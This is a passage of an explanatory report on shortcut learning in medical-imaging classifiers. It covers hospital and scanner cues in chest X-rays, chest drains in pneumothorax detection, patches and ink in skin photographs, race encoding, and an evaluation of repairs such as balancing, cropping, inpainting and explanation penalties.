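Epic could list the inputs of its sepsis models, but a similar list for a neural network that analyzes chest X-rays would be uninformative, because each input is the brightness of one pixel. An X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. The same pixel may show a rib in one patient and the heart in the next, so no single input records that the X-ray was taken at Mount Sinai or that the patient was too ill to leave the bed.

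The network can still infer both facts, usually from several parts of the image. Hospitals use different letters or metal tokens to mark the patient's left and right, and their images differ in borders, contrast and file compression. Very ill patients are often X-rayed in bed with a portable scanner, which changes their position and the direction of the beam. They are also more likely to have tubes and wires on the chest.

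### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a model trained at some hospitals works at others. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Mount Sinai labelled 34.2% of its images as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software there also counted pneumonia that radiologists had mentioned only as a possibility.

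A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two sites combined, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. More surprisingly, its AUROC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

The pooled AUROC can be higher than the AUROC at either hospital because it also compares patients from different hospitals. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia images in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of those without pneumonia came from NIH. So in about 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other patient was at NIH. Knowing the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues checked this with a trivial model that ranked patients by hospital alone, which had an AUROC of 0.861.

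Recognising the hospital was easy. A second network identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. The metal token in the corner was a strong cue, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions pointed to NIH with at least 95% certainty. (This overstates how widely the cue is spread, because the network's value for each region also draws on the pixels around it.)

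Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. Another network identified whether X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8%), so the scanner was useful for predicting it.

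### Balancing the hospitals

Zech and colleagues then changed the mix of patients in the training data without altering the images. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
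| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced set gave the worst result at the training hospitals and the best in Indiana. The images still showed where they came from, but this no longer helped predict pneumonia.

The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 patients there had pneumonia. Balancing also meant discarding most of the data. The network trained on the full, unbalanced pool did better in Indiana (0.815) than the balanced one, presumably because it had far more images to learn from. A hospital choosing between a large confounded dataset and a small balanced one may therefore get better results from the large one, even though the network also learns the shortcut.

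### COVID-19 models with nothing to balance

Balancing requires patients with and without the disease from each source, but early COVID-19 datasets often had only one group from each. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind. The 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from NIH, so every systematic difference between the two collections, medical or not, predicted the label.

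The resulting networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks, which did no better. They also tried counting a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, but the gap remained. Networks trained on the Spanish images instead had a similar loss when tested on the original collections, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

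To find out what the networks used, the researchers swapped the left/right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The marker from the positive image raised the log-odds of COVID-19 in the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the predicted odds by about a million. In another negative image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. These results from individual images don't give the average effect, but a marker should have no effect at all.

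DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss shortcuts. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so some of the performance that remained in the Spanish test may have come from position rather than disease.

### Cutting away everything but the lungs

An obvious repair is to crop the image to the lungs, where pneumonia and COVID-19 appear. Cropping needn't cut out much of the diseased area. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) drew a generous outline around the lungs and heart, which contained on average 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists marked as abnormal in three datasets.

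Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, trained three versions of a COVID-19 network on more than 79,500 images. The version restricted to the lungs was the easiest to explain but had the lowest accuracy, at 91.5%. The drop is hard to interpret because accuracy on images from the same sources would fall whether cropping had removed a shortcut or useful information.

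Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, hid the lungs instead. They scaled each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, covered the middle with a black square up to 300 pixels wide, and trained a network to identify the source dataset from what was left. The AUROC was at least 0.92 for every pair of the four datasets and 0.999 for several. Trimming the images to similar proportions and evening out the contrast barely made the datasets harder to tell apart, and the lowest AUROC was still 0.92.

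The edges of an X-ray are enough to identify its source, and so are the lungs. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 images from each of four large public collections, three American and one Spanish. They converted the images to the same file format and size, then trained networks to identify which collection an image came from after removing different kinds of information from it. The table gives the F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of their best network. Guessing would give about 25%.

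| What the network received | F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| A rectangle around the lungs, with the top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| Only the lung and heart tissue | 99.0% |
| The rectangle, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8% |
| The rectangle, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 93.7% |
| Only the outlines of the organs | 88.6% |
| The rectangle, with all its pixels shuffled | 62.5% |

Shuffling the patches destroys most of the anatomy but hardly changes the score. This suggests that the main cue is brightness and fine texture, which are properties of the lung pixels themselves. The outlines carry a different cue, perhaps because the collections differ in how large the lungs appear. Combining thirteen random distortions of brightness and texture with image blending lowered the score for the rectangle only to 96.0%.

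These experiments show that the information is available, but not that a disease model uses it. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, came closer to testing this by training networks to diagnose five conditions in the Spanish collection with parts of the image missing. With the rectangle around the lungs blacked out, the AUROC was still at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. Birth year, sex and beam direction alone gave 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks had found other information too. A radiology resident who read a sample of the images without lungs identified only 2 of the 35 conditions present, which suggests that this information wasn't anything a doctor would use.

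On NIH images, which came from another hospital, networks trained on lungs cut out along their exact outline mostly did worse than networks trained on whole images (0.53 against 0.72 for fluid, and 0.55 against 0.62 for pneumonia). They did better only for a collapsed lung (0.60 against 0.56). I wouldn't count this heavily against cropping, because Sourget and colleagues tested all the networks on whole NIH images. These included shoulders, borders and text, which were missing from the cropped training images. A fair test of the repair would crop the new hospital's images as well.

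### When erasing is enough

Suppose doctors at one hospital draw an arrow on some X-rays, after the scan, to point out a tumour. If a network learns to rely on the arrow, erasing it and retraining should fix the flaw. The arrow occupies distinct pixels, the rest of the image is the same whether or not anyone drew it, and software can fill the gap without leaving a visible patch.

A left/right marker looks similar but fails on the second point when it identifies the hospital, because the lung texture identifies the hospital too. A network retrained without the marker can use texture instead, much as a network without the asthma column could use the disease count. Erasing the marker is enough only if nothing else in the image identifies the hospital, which the results above make unlikely, or if the hospital doesn't predict the disease.

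The mask can also become a cue. Cropping the image to the outline of the lungs preserves their shape, which fluid or a collapsed lung can change. Sourget and colleagues used a network to detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye in which they had kept only the optic disc (the spot where the nerve leaves the eye). Slightly enlarging the mask for one of the two groups was enough to bring the AUROC to 1.0. A fixed rectangle is therefore safer than an exact outline, although it includes more of the surroundings.

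### A drain in place of a collapsed lung

Some cues overlap the disease in the image. A *pneumothorax* is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung and kill the patient. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. On an X-ray, the tube is much easier to see than the thin edge of the collapsed lung.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the problem by looking at the mistakes made by a copy of CheXNet, a well-known model trained on the NIH images. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain, and then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set. Drains appeared in 80% of them, so most of the "positive" patients had already been treated.

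| Pneumothorax images | AUROC | Share of flagged images that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | |

(The three AUROCs don't quite fit together. With the same comparison images throughout, the overall figure would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, so the comparison groups probably differed.)

A hospital would want an alert for patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain, because doctors may not know about it yet. The overall figure mostly reflects patients who already have a drain. Zech and colleagues point out that testing at another hospital wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem, since doctors there use drains too.

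Cropping can't remove the drain, which runs through the chest. Erasing it would mean filling in the area where the network should detect air, and a poor fill would leave a drain-shaped patch. The data can be balanced by drains if someone records which images have them. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) did this for pneumothorax detection, using data in which men and women had drains at different rates. The network's performance differed significantly between men and women before balancing but not after.

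The old NIH labels still cause problems because they include patients who had already been treated. Partly for this reason, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its main result on a second set of images, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

### Showing the network where the disease is

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, trained a network on such outlines, which marked the pneumothorax along the edge of the collapsed lung and not the drains. One part of the network learned to draw the outline, and a second part then estimated the probability of a pneumothorax.

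They tested the result on 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital, all taken with the patient lying down. Drains were present in 75% of the 677 patients with a pneumothorax on one side and in 13% of the 2,302 without one. The table compares an intermediate version, trained with outlines for 47% of its positive images, with the final version, trained with outlines for all of them.

| Pneumothorax on one side | Intermediate version (AUROC) | Final version (AUROC) |
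| --- | --- | --- |
| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| All | 0.726 | 0.877 |

The gap between patients with and without drains shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. Pneumothorax size can't explain the remaining gap, because about 40% of the pneumothoraces in both groups were under a centimetre wide.

Rueckel and colleagues also made the hardest comparison they could, between patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain and patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. A network that relies on tubes should wrongly rate the second group as more likely to have a pneumothorax. The intermediate version could not tell the two groups apart. The final version did significantly better when the pneumothorax was wider than a centimetre, but a bias remained for the smallest ones. The researchers think this may be because many of those were too small to outline and so were left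 out of the training data.

This is one of the better tests of a repair in the X-ray literature because it targets the shortcut directly, but it doesn't show that the outlines were responsible for the result. The final version also trained on images from additional hospitals, including a small share from the test hospital, and no longer used positive labels that software had taken from written reports. Training two copies on the same images, one with outlines and one without, would have isolated the effect of the outlines.

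Unlike erasing or balancing, this approach doesn't require anyone to know what the shortcut is. If the network learns to find the edge of the lung, it should depend less on both drains and cues that no one has noticed. Rueckel and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis but tested only drains. Skin cancer researchers have tried the reverse, penalising a network for relying on areas marked as irrelevant.

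### Cleaning the dataset first

More recent work tries to remove scanner and hospital cues before model training. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) used X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries to build a free tool called AutoQC. It crops borders, makes brightness more uniform across makes of scanner, and paints over text. It removed all the text from 88.5% of the test images and missed some or all of it in 2.7%; the rest had no text. It also painted over part of the lungs in about one image in 200, because it misclassified jewellery or metal on clothing as an annotation.

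Researchers tested the text removal on networks that identify the direction of the X-ray beam, which technicians often write on the image. A network trained on the original images performed significantly worse when the text was removed, so it had been relying on the text. Networks trained on images without text did well whether or not the test images had text. Removing the text therefore worked when the network was also retrained, but removing it only from the images given to an already trained network made the results worse.

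It is not yet known whether this improves diagnosis at a new hospital. Selby and colleagues tested beam direction rather than a disease, and they plan to study the tool's benefits in use further. The gains at outside hospitals described above came with changes to the training data. Zech and colleagues equalized disease rates, and Rueckel and colleagues added outlines and new images.

Collecting images carefully may matter more than cleaning them afterwards. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared the sharpness and contrast of positive and negative images in four COVID-19 datasets. It found differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of those three, BIMCV, appears to come from the same Valencian source as the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish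 dataset. Networks did learn shortcuts from the Spanish dataset, whose negative images came from a different collection. Curating the positive images well therefore does not prevent shortcuts if the negative images come from elsewhere.

Developers also have to know which differences to look for. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, miss unrecorded differences in the image signal. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a tool, G-AUDIT, that examines a dataset before training and ranks its attributes by their risk of becoming shortcuts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026), the riskiest attributes in one image dataset were the height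 and width of the images and the year of collection. Developers can resize the images, but they can't remove the year by erasing part of the image, so they would need sick and healthy patients from the same years.

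## Skin cancer: training a model to ignore patches and pen marks

Skin photographs are well suited to training that penalises a network for using irrelevant parts of the image, because many of the misleading cues in them are objects that anyone can see and outline.

Dermatologists examine suspicious moles with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that can also take photographs. Researchers train many models on such photographs from the ISIC Archive, a public collection of images from clinics in several countries. Because clinics take photographs differently, some images include a ruler, hair, or gel bubbles under the lens, and some have dark corners where the round lens cut off the view.

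The best-known cue is a coloured patch on the skin near the mole. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They describe the patches as colour calibration charts, while other researchers call them band-aids. Either would give a network an easy way to recognise a benign image.

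Pen marks are a different sort of cue because they can reveal what a doctor suspects, as antibiotic orders did in the sepsis model. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions a theoretical risk that doctors outline lesions more often when they look suspicious. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Julia Winkler and her colleagues at the University of Heidelberg, tested how gentian violet, a surgical ink, affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores for benign moles and caused more false alarms, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). Avoiding skin markings is sensible for new photographs, but it doesn't help with the thousands that already contain ink, patches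 and rulers.

### Painting the patches out

Nauta and colleagues used an image-completion network to replace the patches in the photographs with generated skin. The network had already learned to fill holes in pictures of celebrities' faces, and they trained it further on patch-free skin images with random oval holes near the edges. The available outlines didn't always cover a whole patch, so the researchers enlarged each one slightly, because a leftover rim of colour could have led the network to paint the patch back in.

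They also used these tools to measure how much an ordinary network relied on patches. They painted patches out of benign test images and pasted them into 361 malignant ones, leaving out images where the patch would have covered part of the lesion. For each malignant image they calculated

|P(malignant | image with pasted patch) − P(malignant | original image)|

and averaged the results. They also counted how often the diagnosis changed. The pasted patches significantly increased the number of cancers that the network called benign. An ordinary test on ISIC images can't detect this error, because the collection has no malignant images with patches.

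Nauta and colleagues then retrained the classifier on the painted images. *Special Issue on “Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis*, an editorial, reports that this largely removed the shortcut. (It describes the repair as adding charts to every image, but the paper paints them out.)

Painting could create a new cue, much as masks did in the X-ray experiments. All the patches were in benign images, so all the painted ovals are too, and a retrained network might learn to recognise traces of the painting. Nauta and colleagues checked whether random painted ovals changed the original network's predictions. But that network had never trained on painted images, so the check doesn't test what a retrained network would learn from them. Painting similar ovals into the malignant training images would be a simple precaution.

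### Adding a penalty to training

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, left the photographs alone and changed the quantity that training minimises. For images with at most one marked patch, it is essentially

L = Σ_i ( −ln p_i + λ × |β_i| ).

The sum runs over the training images i. p_i is the probability the network gives to the correct diagnosis, so −ln p_i is the usual prediction error, which is zero when the network is certain of the correct diagnosis. β_i is the importance of the marked patch to the prediction, and is zero if the image has no patch. λ sets how heavily L penalizes importance relative to error. Training adjusts the network's weights to make L as small as possible.

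In an invented example, one set of weights gives a benign image a 95% probability of being benign, with a patch importance of 0.8. A second set gives it 80%, with a patch importance of 0.1. The prediction errors are 0.05 and 0.22, so ordinary training selects the first set. Adding the patch importance with λ = 1 brings the totals to 0.85 and 0.32, so training selects the second. The choice switches at a λ of about 0.25. A λ that is too small leaves the choice unchanged, while one that is too large may make the network discard useful information to avoid the penalty.

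Rieger and colleagues calculate β_i by going through the network layer by layer and splitting its final score into a part from the marked pixels and a part from everything else. An older penalty, called Right for the Right Reasons ("gradient penalty" in this report's later tables), instead measures how much the prediction would change if the marked pixels changed slightly.

Outlining thousands of patches by hand would be slow, so Rieger and colleagues used software to divide each photograph into areas of similar colour and flag those that differed substantially from a typical white person's skin. This rule could also flag darker skin.

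They trained networks on 21,654 ISIC images and tested them with and without the patched images.

| Training | AUROC, images without patches | AUROC, all images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, with patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Rieger and colleagues' penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty worked best, but its advantage over simply leaving out the patched images was only 0.01. The test also could not detect the most dangerous error, because it contained no cancers beside a patch.

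The network in the second row could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions, yet its AUROC was higher when the test included patched images. Those images must be easier to classify for some other reason. Perhaps the moles in them look more harmless, or a bright patch happens to look unlike anything in the cancer images. A high score on patched images therefore doesn't prove that a network uses the patches.

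The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because of the set-up. It needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train on small batches and couldn't try many settings. Their own penalty did worse than expected in a later comparison, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), possibly because that study used a different network and measure of accuracy. Marking the patches still improved results in that study, even though the marks don't cover every spurious predictor in the collection.

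The penalty may not require outlines for many images. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) used outlines for 292 images, 1.5% of its training set, and one extra pass through the data. The corrected network was more accurate than the original on images without patches and less accurate on images with them, as expected if it had lost a shortcut that worked on the patched images.

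### Finding, marking and correcting in a cycle

Rieger and colleagues already knew about the patches. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, describe a procedure, also called Reveal2Revise, for cues that the developer may not know about:

1. Find a suspicious pattern. Software estimates how much each of the network's internal numbers contributed to each prediction, then groups images with similar contributions. A person looks at any unusual group and decides whether its images share a medical sign or something like a band-aid.
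2. Mark the cue. A simple classifier learns to separate the internal numbers of images with and without it. The same classifier can produce a heat map of where the cue is, which software turns into an outline.
3. Correct the network, for example by training it further with a penalty.
4. Test it again on ordinary images and on images with the cue pasted in, then look for the next cue.

In 2025, Pahde and colleagues extended the marking step. Their classifier ranks images by how likely they are to contain the cue, a person checks those near the top, and the classifier is retrained on the corrected labels. Some of the highest-ranked photographs contained a ruler that nobody had labelled. The finding step also identified band-aids, pen marks, light reflections and a bluish tint in the ISIC images.

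To test repairs, researchers added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma images in a collection of 25,331 photographs of eight types of lesion. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with the circle added to each. An unrepaired network tends to classify any lesion inside the circle as melanoma.

The table compares the gradient penalty, which used exact outlines of the circle, with a penalty on the network's internal representation. The second penalty uses a direction h in the internal numbers to represent the circle, and penalises the network during training if moving the numbers along h changes its prediction. VGG16 and ResNet50 are older network designs, and the vision transformer is newer. The figures for all three are in the appendix by Pahde and colleagues.

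| Network and repair | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, images with the circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, none | 85% | 25% |
| VGG16, gradient penalty | 82% | 73% |
| VGG16, internal penalty | 82% | 64% |
| ResNet50, none | 87% | 28% |
| ResNet50, gradient penalty | 84% | 51% |
| ResNet50, internal penalty | 86% | 76% |
| Vision transformer, none | 81% | 27% |
| Vision transformer, gradient penalty | 77% | 59% |
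| Vision transformer, internal penalty | 81% | 31% |

Both penalties worked to some extent on the older networks, at a cost of one to three points on clean images. Neither was consistently better, and the internal penalty barely helped the vision transformer. (Pahde and colleagues also tried subtracting the direction from finished networks, which raised ResNet50's accuracy with the circle to about 60%.)

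The internal penalty's one clear advantage is that it doesn't need an outline. Pahde and colleagues brightened some chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, so the cue covered the whole image. On brightened test images, the internal penalty raised ResNet50's accuracy from 44% to 79%.

### Planted and natural cues

All the 2025 repair results are for cues the researchers planted. Their 2023 paper is more informative about natural cues, because it compares the band-aids already in the ISIC images with text planted in the images of one class. It tested up to four repairs on each of three networks. The table shows accuracy on test images with the cue pasted in, before repair and after whichever repair did best.

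| Network | Natural band-aids, before and after | Planted text, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% → 74.4% | 19.1% → 32.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.8% → 77.5% | 35.6% → 75.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.1% → 80.4% | 30.2% → 79.4% |

The planted text did far more damage. The best repair undid most of that damage in two networks but not in VGG-16, perhaps because the researchers retrained only the last layers, which may have had too little other information to work with.

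For natural band-aids, the largest gain was 2.9 points, even with the best repair chosen for each network. This doesn't necessarily mean the repairs failed, because pasting in a band-aid had lowered accuracy by only five to nine points, and some of that loss may have come from band-aids covering part of the lesion, which no repair could fix. But the result gives little reason to think repairs that work on planted cues also work on natural ones. Planted cues are unusually easy to repair because the researchers know exactly which images contain them and where.

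The full cycle gave similar results. Pahde and colleagues corrected a VGG-16 network for pen marks, then band-aids, then rulers, keeping the earlier penalties in place so that the network wouldn't relearn the old cues. The share of importance falling on a band-aid dropped from 45.5% to 15.7%, and on a ruler from 24.2% to 8.5%. Accuracy rose by only about three points each on images with band-aids or rulers pasted in, and by 0.6 points on images with pen marks pasted in. Accuracy on the original images hardly changed.

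### Classifying a lesion that isn't visible

A harder problem for these repairs is that a network may not need any of the objects people have marked. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained and tested networks on images with the lesion hidden. They first blacked out the area inside its outline, then covered it with a black rectangle to hide its border, and finally enlarged the rectangle to cover about 70% of the image.

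In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. The table shows AUROCs for both versions on 2,594 ISIC images, which the researchers repeatedly split into training and test sets.

| What they hid | Real surroundings | Average surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- |
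| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| The lesion, along its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| The lesion, under a rectangle | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| About 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With most of the image hidden, the network still reached an AUROC of 0.711. It also reached 0.715 on 872 images from a separate teaching atlas, so the cues weren't peculiar to one collection. On 100 other ISIC images with nothing hidden, 157 German dermatologists had an AUROC of 0.67, though the comparison is loose because the images and the mix of diagnoses differed. Entirely blank images gave 0.50, the level expected by chance.

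The right-hand column suggests that part of the result has an innocent explanation. With average surroundings, the images differ almost only in the black rectangle. Its position follows the lesion's, and the researchers made it larger where a lesion was too big for the standard size. The resulting AUROC of 0.598 is nearly halfway from chance to 0.711. Size is a real medical sign, since melanomas tend to be bigger than benign moles, but Bissoto and colleagues point out that the photographs don't show lesions at a consistent scale.

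The rest must come from the surrounding skin or from how the clinics took the photographs. To find out which cues mattered, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven by hand: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. None was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in their images, though *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites another study that found strong correlations for black frames and rulers. The networks may combine many weak cues, but Bissoto and colleagues think the main cues are more likely to be differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see, and so can't outline in order to penalise the model for using them.

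### Trying to unlearn seven cues at once

Bissoto and colleagues then tried a repair called Learning Not to Learn. Seven small classifiers are trained to detect the seven cues from the network's internal numbers. At the same time, training adjusts the network's earlier layers to make the cues harder to detect, while the main classifier keeps learning the diagnosis.

They tested it with a "trap" set of images, chosen so that the link between the cues and the diagnosis in training was reversed in testing. A network that relies on the cues should do worse than chance. The table shows AUROCs for one design, ResNet18, on the trap images and on two sets from the teaching atlas.

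| Training | Trap images | Atlas, dermatoscope images | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Average surroundings | 0.624 | 0.705 | Not tested |

Learning Not to Learn improved all three results but left the network close to chance on the trap images. Replacing the surroundings worked better on those images but slightly worse on the atlas. Replacing the surroundings can't remove hair or gel bubbles that lie across the lesion, and it discards skin that may contain useful information. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that methods for removing bias aren't ready for skin-lesion models.

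Parts of this argument have good replies. The hidden-lesion experiments show that other information is available, but a network that can see the lesion may use that other information much less. Bissoto and colleagues' comparison of which images each network treated as similar supports this, because lesion size and position had much more influence in networks trained with the lesion hidden. The trap set is also deliberately harsher than real data. Later penalties did better against a single planted circle, though that is easier than removing seven natural cues. The small gains on natural band-aids give Bissoto and colleagues' pessimism some support.

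### Cues outside the outline

A penalty on a marked region doesn't stop the network from using cues outside it, just as erasing the marker from an X-ray leaves the lung texture. Reveal2Revise may find some of the remaining cues, but it can miss others. Pahde and colleagues note that a cue the network uses for most images may not stand out as unusual. In their 2023 work on estimating children's ages from hand X-rays, one search method missed a letter "L" that another found. The images had been scaled to show all hands at a similar size, so the letter looked larger in images of smaller hands.

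A low importance score doesn't prove that the network has stopped using a cue, even a marked one. In the vision transformer with the planted circle, the internal penalty reduced the measured sensitivity to the circle from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The measure covers only small changes along one direction at one layer, so the circle could still affect the prediction in other ways. In ResNet50, by contrast, the gradient penalty hardly changed the share of importance falling on the circle (from 55% to 53%), yet accuracy on images with the circle rose from 28% to 51%.

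Judging these two repairs by the importance scores that Pahde and colleagues report would have meant choosing the one that barely worked. Adding the cue to clean images tests more directly what the network does with it, but only if someone already knows about the cue.

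## Race inside image and language models: erasing an internal feature

A developer can't outline a patient's race on a chest X-ray the way they can outline a coloured patch on a skin photograph. Radiologists widely assumed that X-rays didn't reveal race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested that assumption by training neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from medical images. The AUROC was at least 0.91 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

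The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation and didn't find one. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65.

Damaging the images didn't do much to hide race either. Filtering out the broad shapes left pictures that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise as X-rays, yet networks trained on them still identified race well. Clipping the brightest areas, such as bone, left an AUROC of about 0.95. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Even with images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, they did better than chance. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that making a model "colorblind" by removing the features that carry race could be impossible in medical imaging.

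Some results point the other way. When they trained on data with an equal distribution of disease, the AUROC fell to 0.75, perhaps because disease had been helping the model predict race, or perhaps only because the balanced dataset was smaller. They also cite an earlier study of 1,296 patients that reached an AUROC of only 0.66. And the finding doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex, but not race, from heart ultrasound videos at a new institution. Its experiments suggest that any success the networks had with race came from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

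For chest X-rays, though, the basic result is solid, so a hospital can leave race out of the inputs, as the makers of the care-programme algorithm did, and the network could still infer race from the images.

### Encoding and use

A diagnostic network may be able to identify a patient's race without doing so, or may identify it without relying on it for diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different races, but acknowledge that they measured no new disparities. They were referring to studies such as *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which found that networks labelled ill patients as healthy more often in under-served groups.

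The usual test of whether a disease network encodes race is to freeze the trained network, take the internal values from just before its last layer, and train a new classifier to predict race from them. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that a positive result means little. They ran the test with four networks on CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays from Stanford. The table gives the AUROC for telling each racial group from the other two.

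| Network that supplied the internal numbers | White | Asian | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs, no X-rays | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network in the third row had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned a racial shortcut for disease. Race can still be predicted from its numbers as accurately as from the disease network's. A disease network could therefore carry information about race simply because it keeps much of the information in the image.

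Suppose a network computes two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂. Its disease score is h₁ + h₂, and race can be predicted from h₁ − h₂. The diagnosis and a race classifier both need h₁ and h₂, but if the sum and the difference are unrelated across patients, the disease score contains no information about race. Glocker and colleagues think such a network may be safe to use, even though the reading test would flag it.

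The researchers then looked for signs that the model used race. Among patients whose X-rays were not labeled "no finding" (meaning healthy), the model wrongly predicted that label for 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients. The Black patients were about eight years younger on average. When the researchers resampled the test images so that the groups matched in age and disease rates, the difference in error rates disappeared.

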